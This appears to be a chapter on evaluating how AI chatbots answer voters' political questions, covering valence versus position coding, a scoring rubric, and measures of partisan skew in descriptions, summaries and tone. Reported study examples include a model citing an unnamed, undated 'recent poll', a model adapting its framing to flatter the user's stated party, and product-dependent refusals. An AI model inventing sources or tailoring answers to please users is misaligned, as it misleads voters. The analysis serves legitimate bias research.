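### Separating valence from position in manifestos

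Researchers who study old election programmes can't survey the voters of, say, 1950 to find out what they agreed on. Franzmann and Kaiser (2006), in *Locating Political Parties in Policy Space*, therefore used the coded manifestos to separate the two kinds of issue. As Dinas and Gemenis describe the method, a regression predicts a category's share of each programme from the party that wrote it. If the share differs clearly between parties, the category counts as positional and is assigned to the left or the right. Otherwise it counts as valence.

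The following invented percentages come from three elections in one country.

| Category | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Expansion | 7, 9, 8 | 8, 7, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Free Enterprise | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 10, 11 |

All three parties average 8% on education, so knowing the party doesn't help predict the share. Education is therefore a valence category here, although the Manifesto Project's standard index would count the same statements as left-wing. The parties average 2%, 5% and 10% on free enterprise, so that category is positional.

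Even a positional category may contain some common ground, so the researcher next subtracts the lowest party's share from every party's share. In the third election, the free enterprise shares of 3%, 6% and 11% become 0%, 3% and 8%. The researcher then calculates each party's score with the same formula as the standard index. Finally, the researcher averages each score with the party's scores from the elections before and after, using weights that depend on the time between elections.

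This approach lets left and right mean different things in different countries and periods. Franzmann and Kaiser have published scores for 35 countries, with data up to 2010. For Greek parties, Dinas and Gemenis estimated the method's reliability at 0.71 and 0.73 in two comparisons between elections, against 0.59 and 0.65 for the standard index. Some of that advantage arises because the method averages across elections, which makes any series look steadier. In the tests by Di Leo and colleagues, GPT-3.5's scores fitted this alternative index better than the standard one.

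However, how much parties emphasize an issue doesn't always show whether they agree on it. Every party opposes corruption, but a protest party might devote a fifth of its programme to it while the others devote 1%. The regression would then treat corruption as a positional category. The method also only excludes the valence categories it identifies, which can improve an answer key for left-right positions but doesn't provide one for competence.

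### Why competence has no answer key

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether Ellen Marsh, the invented state senator running for governor, is competent on the economy. Manifesto coding can't answer this even for her party. Its Political Authority category includes a party's claims to be competent and its attacks on rivals as incompetent, but the category's percentage measures how often the party wrote such things, which has little to do with whether they are true. The standard left-right index counts the category as right-wing, so a socialist party that claims competence more often appears to move right.

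Votes don't help much either. Two senators could vote identically for ten years and have the same ideal point, even if one of them wrote the state budget and the other had no part in writing it.

Magyar and colleagues know of no systematic measure of valence that covers many countries and elections. The partial measures they describe rely on news reports or voters' opinions. Clark, for example, coded a news digest for signs of parties' competence, integrity and unity in nine West European countries between 1976 and 1998. Other researchers use survey questions about how much voters like a party's leader or which party they think can best handle the most important problem. Because these sources record a party's image, they could confirm the claim that voters trust Marsh's party on the economy, but not that the party deserves that trust.

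### Splitting the question

A researcher can handle the voter's question more easily by dividing it into four parts. Suppose Marsh was a mayor for four years before she joined the senate.

| Part | What the voter might want to know | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which economic policies does she support? | Her plan, questionnaire answers and dated statements |
| Record | What did she do as mayor, and what happened to the city's economy? | Budgets, council votes, official statistics |
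| Causal effect | How much of that was due to her? | Studies that compare the city with similar ones |
| Standard of judgment | Which results matter most, and how good is good enough? | Nothing |

Positions and records are ordinary factual matters, with all the problems of dating and coverage that other reference data for individuals have. Causal effects are harder. Say that unemployment in Marsh's city fell from 7% to 5% while she was mayor, and that in a group of similar cities it fell from 7% to 5.5%. The simplest estimate of her effect subtracts the other cities' change from her city's:

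(5 − 7) − (5.5 − 7) = −0.5 percentage points.

That looks like a modest success, but if another researcher compares her city with different ones, where unemployment fell from 7% to 4.8%, the estimate becomes (5 − 7) − (4.8 − 7) = +0.2, which means her city did slightly worse than the others. Neither estimate separates Marsh's effect from that of the city council or of a factory that opened in her second year. Evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers about causes, but usually more than one remains.

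Evidence can't determine which standard to judge a politician by. If unemployment fell and the city's debt doubled, a voter who cares most about jobs and a voter who cares most about debt can agree on all the facts and still disagree about Marsh. They may also mean different things by "competent", since one might be thinking of results and the other of whether the decisions were sensible, even if they turned out badly.

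### Refuse, judge, attribute or restate

Refusing to answer keeps a model from pushing the voter towards a candidate or giving a verdict that nobody can verify. But evidence can address three of the four parts, and a full refusal withholds those too, so the voter doesn't even learn that Marsh was a mayor. Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on the product. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, the 2024 study of the European Parliament elections, found that Gemini mostly declined to rate parties while ChatGPT rated them consistently.

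If the model gives a judgment instead, it answers the voter's question, and sometimes it should. When a court has convicted a city treasurer of stealing from the city, the right answer to "Is he honest with public money?" is a plain no. Most cases are less clear, and then the model has to choose a standard that the voter may never see. In the European study, ChatGPT's ratings were related to parties' attitudes to European integration and to how democratic they seemed. Many voters would use those standards, but a voter who wants less integration would reverse the first one. The wide gap between ChatGPT's ratings of the Greens and of the Identity and Democracy group therefore can't be scored as correct or incorrect. The ratings are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current versions of either chatbot.

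Another option is to report what named people and organisations think of her. This replaces an evaluation with facts that a researcher can check, such as whether the chamber of commerce called Marsh's budget reckless in March. The difficulty is choosing whom to quote. The title of *Our issue positions are strong and our opponents' valence is weak*, a study of party campaigns in ten West European democracies, sums up how parties like to present themselves and each other. An answer built from campaign statements could easily repeat each side's account of its own policies and its attacks on the other side's character.

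Quoting both sides can also create false balance. If Marsh's supporters say that unemployment fell and her critics say that it rose, a model that reports only these claims leaves out the official statistics that show which is right. An answer is also falsely balanced if it gives one dissenting economist as much room as forty who agree. The model should first state what the record establishes, then attribute only what remains in dispute and indicate how common each view is.

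Finally, the model can break the question into parts that can be checked, answer those, and let the voter decide what standard to apply. This gives her the most information and steers her the least. The answer is longer, though, and someone who wanted a yes or no may find it evasive. It can also be slanted by what it omits. A model that reports unemployment but leaves out the debt favours Marsh, even if it offers no praise. Some qualities can't be fully broken down into checkable parts. "Is she trustworthy?" is partly a question about broken promises and false statements, but most people mean more than that.

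Restating seems the best default, with attributed judgments where voters would want to know how others see the candidate. A direct verdict is defensible when the facts would lead to the same conclusion under any standard a reasonable voter might hold. That condition is open to argument, so a benchmark should probably reserve direct verdicts for extreme cases like the convicted treasurer.

### What models did in the 2024 US election

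The largest set of evidence on evaluative questions comes from the project that Kulp described, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 573 questions, asked each one in 22 versions, and ran most of these daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. All the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, date from before July 2024, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

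One group of questions asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "divisive", "competent" and so on. The replies were free text, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini score each one from 0 to 1 on how strongly it pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, some other answer, or uncertainty. They dropped the scores for other answers and uncertainty, and rescaled the three candidates' scores to add up to 100.

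Trump scored high for "divisive", "corrupt", "temperamental" and "charismatic", and low for "compassionate" and "diplomatic". Harris scored high for "compassionate" and "honorable". Biden, who had left the race two days before the test began, scored higher than both for "collaborative", "diplomatic", "pragmatic" and "principled". Harris and Trump scored about the same for "competent", "qualified", "ethical" and "trustworthy".

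The rescaling makes these scores easy to overinterpret. Suppose a model's reply gets 0.06 for Harris, 0.03 for Trump, 0.01 for Biden and 0.90 for uncertainty. The rescaled scores are 60, 30 and 10, which looks like a firm preference for Harris even though most of the original score went to uncertainty. This matters in practice because "other" and "unsure" accounted for more than 40% of the total score for every trait.

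The scores don't establish bias either. The question doesn't specify whether the model should give its own judgment or the public's view, and there is no reference answer for the model's own judgment. Safety training may also have shaped the replies. All three candidates got middling scores for "weak" and "fragile", despite months of public debate about Biden's age. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models to avoid those associations.

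Models declined more often for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than for "popular", "tenacious" and "divisive". Some of that pattern is sensible, because polls can show who is popular and there is no comparable evidence for who is ethical. But refusal rates also varied by model. They were highest for GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, and by far the lowest for Perplexity's model, which searches the web.

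Cen and colleagues also compared scores before and after 5 August, the date they use for Harris's nomination. Biden's share fell on nearly every trait. Harris gained almost all of what he lost on "likable" and "compassionate", while Trump gained most of it on "competent", "qualified" and "trustworthy". Harris's score rose for "honest" but fell for "ethical". Most people would expect those two traits to move together, so it is hard to believe that the scores reflect a coherent view of her character. The first period lasted only two weeks, and the researchers caution that the comparison can't show what the nomination caused.

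### When an attributed judgment is wrong

The same project included questions about other people's judgments, such as which candidate voters believe will handle the economy best. The answers can be checked against polls. In mid-September, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search replied that recent polls showed more confidence in Harris than in Trump. Within days it was giving different answers, including that the polls were split.

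Without web search, Gemini could not look up recent polls, but it often cited "a recent poll" in which 40% of voters trusted the Democratic candidate on the economy and 35% the Republican. It did not name the pollster or the candidates, or give a date. A reader would probably trust this reply more than a bare opinion, although it is less useful than a refusal.

Small changes of wording can make a judgment harder to check. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the share of voters with a favourable view of Harris and added that the figure "still reflects a net unfavorable rating", which is either true or false. A day later, its comment was that the figure "still reflects the challenges she faces in public perception", a description that could fit almost any politician.

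In another of the project's examples, the valence language changed with the user's stated party. When the prompt began "I am a Democrat", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that Democrats generally want wider access to healthcare and affordability, while Republicans often prioritise market-based solutions and individual choice. When the prompt began "I am a Republican", it included lower costs among Republicans' priorities. Nearly everyone wants affordable healthcare, so in each case the model attributed a shared goal to the user's own party. This example covers one question on one day, but a test could look for the same pattern.

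The design probably made careful answers rarer than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers told models to reply in 100 words or fewer and cut replies off at 128 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to break a question into parts. They also queried the models through developers' interfaces, and the public chatbots may behave differently.

A model's answer can contain an evaluation even when nobody asks for one. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a range of models to describe prominent and controversial figures from recent history, in English and in Chinese. A model then rated how positive or negative each description was about the person. The same model's moral assessments differed between the two languages, and Western and non-Western models disagreed about figures involved in geopolitical conflicts.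 These differences show that the descriptions contain judgments, but not which model or language judges a person correctly, for the same reason that no one can grade ChatGPT's party ratings.

### Scoring each part

A grader can split a model's answer into claims, assign each claim to one part of the question, and score the parts separately. The main choice is how heavily to punish errors. If a correct claim earns 1 point, silence or "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong claim loses k points, then a model that is right with probability p can expect

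p − k(1 − p)

points from making the claim. This is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 1, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3 it needs to be more than 75% sure. A heavier penalty makes sense for claims that a voter can't easily check.

| Part | Earns 1 point | Earns 0 | Loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Matches the dated reference data | Missing, or "I don't know" | Wrong policy or wrong side (−1) |
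| Record | Matches official figures or votes | Missing, or "I don't know" | Wrong, or presented as disputed when the figures settle it (−1) |
| Causal effect | Fits the range of published estimates, or admits that the evidence is unsettled | Missing | Credit or blame stated as fact without support (−3) |
| Attributed judgment | Names who said it and when, and the source confirms it | "Critics say", with no name | Misquoted or invented (−3) |
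| Standard of judgment | States which standards would lead to which verdict | No verdict and no standard | A verdict stated as fact (−1) |

The penalty for a false dispute is meant to discourage false balance. For the standard of judgment, a grader could also use yes-or-no checks for praise and criticism like those in *Polistemics*. Before the test, people who support different parties need to agree on a separate list of the extreme cases that justify a direct verdict.

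Suppose the answer key for Marsh has one position (her plan to cut business taxes) and two items of record (unemployment and debt). One model replies: "Yes, Marsh is competent on the economy. She cut her city's unemployment from 7% to 5%." Another replies: "Unemployment fell from 7% to 5% while Marsh was mayor, but the city's debt doubled. It's unclear how much her policies contributed. If you care most about jobs, her record looks good, and if you care most about debt, it looks poor." A third declines to answer.

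| Part | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Record | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Causal effect | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard of judgment | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first model loses 3 points for "She cut", which credits Marsh with a fall that also occurred in similar cities. The second model does best but gets no points for position, because its answer never mentions her tax plan. A single total would hide that omission, and a voter who wants to know what Marsh would do as governor would need to know about the plan.

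## Measuring partisan skew in descriptions and summaries

Partisan skew is a systematic difference between parties in the errors, omissions or tone of a model's descriptions. Measuring it requires a comparison across many politicians or parties. The score for a single answer about Ellen Marsh, the invented candidate for governor, doesn't show whether the model treats her party better than its rivals. A model with a high average score can still be skewed, because the average doesn't show which party the mistakes concern.

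### Four forms of skew

| Form | What the model does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal accuracy | Makes more mistakes about one party | It gets 90% of Democrats' positions right and 80% of Republicans' |
| Unequal direction of error | Makes mistakes that tend to go one way | It is wrong equally often about both, but its mistakes make Republicans look more extreme and Democrats more moderate |
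| Unequal omission | Leaves out more of what one party said | Its summary includes six of ten Democratic proposals and three of ten Republican ones |
| Unequal tone | Describes one party more warmly | Democrats "fight for" a policy and Republicans "push" theirs |

Unequal accuracy is the simplest to measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the figures in the table come from 100 questions about each party. The standard error of the gap is

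√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05,

so the 95% interval around the 10-point gap runs from about 0 to 20 points. With so few questions, the true gap could be close to nothing.

Even a large, certain gap may have a cause other than party. If the Republican sample contains more first-time candidates, about whom the model has less information, a fairer test would compare incumbents with incumbents. But voters who ask about the Republicans would still get worse answers, so a researcher should report the gap both for all candidates and for incumbents only.

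### Shift and stretch

To measure the direction of errors, a researcher needs signed errors, which are the model's placements minus the reference placements. Take a scale on which higher numbers are more conservative, and let eD and eR be the average signed errors for Democrats and Republicans. Two simple combinations separate favouring a side from exaggerating both:

shift = (eR + eD) / 2

stretch = (eR − eD) / 2

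Suppose the Democrats are really at 3 and the Republicans at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model places them at 2.2 and 6.2. Then eD is −0.8 and eR is 1.2. The shift is (1.2 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.2, so on average the model places the parties slightly too far in the conservative direction. The stretch is (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.0, so the model places each party about a point too far outwards, which increases the distance between them from 2 points to 4. A negative stretch would mean that the model had reduced the distance.

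The shift and the stretch have different consequences for a voter who wants the closest party. The real midpoint between the parties is 4, and the model's is 4.2. A voter at 4.1 is closer to the Republicans, but the model's placements would match her with the Democrats. The shift alone causes this, since the stretch moves both parties equally far from the midpoint. The stretch makes both parties look further from moderate voters than they are, which could discourage some people from voting and hurt whichever party is campaigning on its moderation.

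Both numbers are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that places Republicans two points too far right on abortion and two points too far left on trade has an eR of zero across the two issues. Researchers should therefore calculate shift and stretch for each issue before averaging.

### Do models exaggerate the differences between parties?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They compared the models' placements with the average positions Democratic and Republican voters gave for themselves. Survey respondents had also placed the parties, so the models could be compared with people. The results for health insurance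 follow, on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance).

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own positions | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Respondents' placements of the party | 2.88 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3.5's placements of the party | 2.30 | 6.90 |

Measured against the voters, GPT-3.5 has a shift of 0.6 and a stretch of 1.4. The respondents have almost no shift and a stretch of about 0.2.

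Jeoung and colleagues summarise exaggeration with a number called γ (gamma), which they define by the equation

model's Republican placement = (1 + γ) × Republican voters' average − γ × Democratic voters' average.

Solving for γ gives the model's error for Republicans divided by the distance between the two groups of voters. A γ of 0 means no exaggeration, and a γ of 1 means the model exaggerates the Republicans' position by that full distance. For GPT-3.5 on health insurance, γ is (6.90 − 4.90) / (4.90 − 3.10) = 1.11. Averaged over the ten questions, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people.

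The averages depend heavily on questions where the voters barely differ, because γ divides by that difference. On the role of women, Republican voters averaged 2.83 and Democratic voters 2.56. Llama 2 placed the Republican Party at 4.0, just over a point too high, and got a γ of 4.18. The respondents' γ on the same question was 3.26, which accounts for most of their overall average. On the six questions where the voters are more than a point apart, the average γ falls to 0.03 for the respondents, 0.65 for GPT-4 and 1.24 for GPT-3.5. Small denominators therefore don't explain the difference between people and these two models.

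A larger weakness is that γ, as the equation defines it, uses only the Republican placement. GPT-4's average signed errors were about −1.46 for Democrats and 0.46 for Republicans, which gives a shift of −0.50 and a stretch of 0.96. GPT-4 therefore placed the parties too far apart and, on average, too far left, and most of the error was in its placement of Democrats. GPT-4's γ of 0.89 does not reveal any of these patterns.

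### Voters are not the party

The models had to place each party, but the reference data describe its voters, and the two parties' politicians may be further apart than their voters are. Suppose, in the earlier example, that 3 and 5 are the voters' averages and that the politicians are at 2.4 and 5.8. The model's placements of 2.2 and 6.2 have a stretch of 1.0 against the voters but only 0.3 against the politicians, so most of the apparent exaggeration would be a correct description of the parties.

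A mismatch in dates could add to the problem. The survey file goes back to 1948 and contains nearly 16,000 Republican answers to a single question, so the averages must cover many election years. The prompts named no year, and a model would reasonably describe the parties as they were when its training data ended. If the parties have moved apart since the earlier surveys, an accurate description of the present would look exaggerated compared with those averages.

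The comparison with survey respondents avoids part of this problem, because they also placed the parties rather than the parties' voters. These models put the parties further apart than the respondents did, but the comparison doesn't show which placements were right. Respondents who aren't sure where a party stands may choose the middle of the scale, which would move their average towards it.

The study is good evidence that the models differ from people, but weak evidence that the models misplaced the parties. Expert placements or candidates' own questionnaire answers would be a better reference for judging accuracy. All six models are also several generations old.

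The same doubt applies to the remedies. Jeoung and colleagues tried warning the models about stereotyping, asking them for reasons, and asking them to revise their answers. For GPT-4, each remedy cut the measured reliance on a party's most distinctive position by more than two thirds. But a milder answer isn't necessarily more accurate, and if a party's politicians really do hold the distinctive position, the warning may have made the description worse.

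### Changing only the party name

Researchers can measure partisan skew without a perfect reference by keeping a text the same and changing only the name attached to it. Any systematic change in the model's answer must then come from the name.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election programmes and presented each one once without a party and once with each of four party names. One statement reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and its altered versions begin with phrases such as "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats". Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, classified each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

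Compared with no name, the Greens' name raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7 points. The name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) raised the probability of "negative" by 17.2 points.

The experiment repeats one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) ran with ten human coders, who were also swayed by the names of the Greens and the FPÖ but not by those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people, but whether the effect is larger in models depends on the calculation. The Greens' name moved the human coders by 22 points. It moved the models by 45.6 points in a comparable calculation, which adjusts for differences between the statements, but by 13.9 points under the more cautious method.

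It is debatable whether this counts as a mistake. "Modern and objective" could mean almost anything, and a reader who knows that the FPÖ wrote it has good reason to expect restrictions. The party's name is useful evidence if the task is to guess what the party wants, but if the task is to report what the statement says, the model has added a position that isn't there. Voters would be served worst when asking about a politician who disagrees with her party, because the party's name would pull the description towards its usual view.

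*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger version with real motions from three parliaments.

| Country | Motions | Years | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers kept only the clauses of each motion that propose an action, to exclude persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against. They then repeated the question with the motion attributed to each party in turn. Their Entity Bias Index is the resulting change in support, in percentage points. If a model backs 120 of 200 motions when no party is named and 100 of them when they are attributed to the Dutch right-wing PVV, the index for the PVV is (100 − 120) / 200 = −10%.

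The names of right-wing parties, including the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox, most consistently reduced models' support for motions. The effect was strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B were exceptions, with shifts that had little to do with ideology. Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, while Llama 2 7B tended to become more supportive whichever party was named. A single party's index is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with those of other parties.

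These results concern the model's own vote, not how accurately it describes a party. However, researchers could use the data Chen and colleagues collected to test descriptions, by asking a model how each party voted on a motion and checking the answer. The models in the study are small or old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The most striking figures come from a test of character judgments in *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which covers the United States and India. Researchers from the company Enkrypt AI gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more plausible. For the US parties, the models linked positive descriptions with the Democrats 600 times and with the Republicans 48 times.

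The forced choice exaggerates such gaps, because a model that rates one sentence only slightly more plausible may still choose it every time. The comparison of leaders set Biden, Obama and Kennedy against Trump, Nixon and Bush. Because Nixon resigned over a scandal, equal honesty scores for him and Kennedy would not obviously be fair. The test can reveal associations that might affect a description, but it contains no policy positions.

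### What summaries leave out

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured what five models omitted when summarising European Parliament debates. They extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with that speaker's speech, so their evidence concerns individual politicians.

Comparing the points a speaker made with the points a summary attributes to her shows whether the summary omitted her views or misrepresented them. Suppose a member makes five points, and the summary attributes three points to her, of which she made two. The summary captured two of her five points (40%), and a low figure here means omission. Two of its three claims about her are right (67%), and a low figure here means misattribution. Ordinary measures of summary quality compare the whole summary with the whole debate, so they can give a high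 score to a summary that reports a speaker's opposition as support.

The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what other speakers said. The models also tended to skip speeches in the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. A researcher who finds a gap between parties in another parliament should therefore check that speaking order or language doesn't explain it.

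Cunningham and colleagues found that telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help prevent omissions. Having them summarise each speech separately before combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order, but the differences between parties and languages remained.

Omission can favour the right as well as the left. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles in random order and measured the leaning of their summaries. An even summary would contain about a third of each. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, which reached 66% in one version of Google's Gemma 3, while smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned left. Centrist content was the most consistently under-represented, at between 4% and 22%. Such a summary would make opinion seem more divided than it was in the articles,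 even if each sentence correctly reported its source.

### Tone

A model can be equally accurate about both sides and still treat their tone differently. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of US news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. In Edge, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones.

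The summaries softened about a third of the articles that took a partisan stance, and did so unevenly. This table shows how often a summary was more neutral towards a party than its source, averaged over the three browsers.

| Article's stance | Articles | Summary more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| For Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

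Praise and criticism of Democrats disappeared at nearly the same rate, while praise of Republicans disappeared almost twice as often as criticism of them. Edge had the widest gap, omitting 53% of the praise of Republicans and 24% of the criticism.

Whether summarising favours Republicans depends on whether one measures the ratio of critical to favourable articles or the total amount of criticism. Before summarising, there were about 5.0 anti-Republican articles for every pro-Republican one. The percentages in the table imply that this ratio rises to about 6.6 among articles that kept their stance, which is worse for Republicans. But roughly 950 critical articles became milder, compared with only 340 favourable ones, so a reader would see far less criticism of Republicans in total.

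Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect how the source articles express their stances. A summary can easily drop the adjectives an article uses to praise a politician, but if an article reports a court ruling against him, a summary that keeps the facts would still look negative. Their sample included coverage of Trump's legal cases, so even an accurate summariser may produce some of the asymmetry. To test this, a researcher would have to compare articles that express praise and criticism in similar ways.

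### Who judges the tone?

The people who rate tone have political views of their own, which may affect their ratings. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite a meta-analysis by Webb Williams and colleagues that found that coders' partisanship and gender affected their decisions, though these effects often did not carry over to new settings.

The make-up of a panel of judges can decide the result. Suppose the judges rate matching descriptions of a Democrat and a Republican from −2 (hostile) to 2 (flattering).

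| Judges | Description of the Democrat | Description of the Republican | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.2 | 0.2 | Republican, by 0.4 |
| Republicans | 0.5 | −0.5 | Democrat, by 1.0 |

A panel split equally between the parties would find that the model favours the Democrat by 0.3, while one with four Democrats to every Republican would find that it favours the Republican by 0.12. Neither average is very informative here, because Democratic and Republican judges disagree about the direction of the skew. It is better to report the two groups' ratings separately and to treat a skew as established only when both groups see it.

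Replacing human judges with a model doesn't remove the problem. When GPT-4o and human coders classified the Austrian statements, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for statements labelled with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those labelled with the FPÖ's. A model used to judge tone may therefore be less reliable for some parties than for others. Hiding the party names can help, although the policies in a description will often reveal the party.

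### Paired prompts

AI companies mostly test for political bias by comparing how a model responds to opposing viewpoints. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company describes a set of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' approach to healthcare and the other for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked three things:

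- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers were equally helpful, deep and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledged counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89% and two Claude models at 94% and 95%. The comparison wasn't fully equal because the Claude models had a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) that asked for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for that model, tested without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for the previous model.

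The choice of grader matters somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with another Claude model on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differed most on Llama 4's answers.

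OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

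OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, that rate could be as high as 2%. The evaluation left out web search, which many voters' questions would trigger.

### Why passing doesn't show accuracy

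Neither company's test compares the answers with a record of what parties or politicians support. Suppose a model writes three thoughtful paragraphs on each party's healthcare policy, with the same number of caveats, but falsely claims that the Democrats would ban private insurance and that the Republicans would abolish all public programmes. A test of equal treatment can't detect these errors, because the two answers are equally deep and helpful. In terms of signed errors, the model has a large stretch and no shift.

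Higher scores can also come from tasks that don't involve description. Anthropic attributes the improvement in its newer model to more even treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. This makes the model fairer, but it doesn't show whether the model can accurately describe a senator's position on Medicare.

Paired prompts catch faults that an accuracy test would miss. A model that helps only one side write a speech, or that adds warnings only to conservative arguments, could still describe every position correctly. OpenAI notes that emphasis or style can slant a response even when each fact is correct. A developer who wants accurate and fair descriptions therefore needs both kinds of test.

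### When unequal treatment is correct

Accuracy and equal treatment can also conflict, because politicians' records differ. If Marsh has published a housing plan with twelve measures and her opponent has two sentences on the subject, a model could describe both at equal length only by cutting her plan or padding his.

The conflict is sharper for criticism. Suppose official records contain serious findings, such as fines and court rulings, with six against one candidate and two against her opponent. A summary that reports three of the six and one of the two covers half the findings against each candidate. It contains three times as much criticism of the first candidate, as it should. A summary that reports two findings against each covers a third of hers and all of his, even though it looks balanced.

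Graders should compare rates of error and omission rather than counts of favourable and unfavourable sentences. This works only if people on both sides accept the list of findings. If one party controls the body that investigates complaints, the official record may be skewed, and a model that reproduces it faithfully will pass on that skew.

The companies' rules allow some one-sided coverage. OpenAI, for example, penalises it only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Someone has to decide where they do, and partisans often disagree about that. The record can settle the question for a vote or an official questionnaire response, but a grader may have to accept more than one answer about whether a policy worked.

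### Exaggerated positions and softened words

Jeoung and colleagues found that models overstated the differences between the US parties when working from memory. When Caliskan and colleagues had models code manifestos, the models placed parties too close to the centre. *Polistemics* found that models often softened parties' language. The studies measured different things, so these findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

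A single sentence can exaggerate a party's position while softening its language, or do the reverse. Suppose a party calls rent caps "a disgraceful attack on property" but wants to abolish them only for new buildings. A model that writes "The party favours removing rent caps" has left out both the harsh language and the limit to new buildings.

The methods also produce different errors. A model working from memory relies on a party's general image, and people tend to write about how parties differ. In sentence-by-sentence coding, misclassified statements probably cause some of the compression.

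The reference data also matter. In the following example, the model's placements are always 2.2 for the Democrats and 6.2 for the Republicans, and only the reference data change.

| Reference | Democrats | Republicans | Shift | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Politicians | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Party programmes | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

The same answers exaggerate the parties' differences when the reference is their voters and understate them when it is their programmes.

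Models do not always exaggerate political differences when working from memory, or understate them when summarising a text. Working from memory, GPT-5 generally placed Swiss Social Democrats closer to the centre than their votes did. News summaries that left out the centre made politics look more polarised, even though the model had the full text.

A direct test would compare one model's answers about the same politicians with and without a supplied text, scoring both sets against the same reference and reporting shift, stretch and tone separately. The Austrian experiment suggests that the results would depend heavily on how clear the text is. When a politician's statement is vague, a model may infer the position from the party's name and reputation, even with the politician's own words in the prompt.

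## Audits of chatbots during elections

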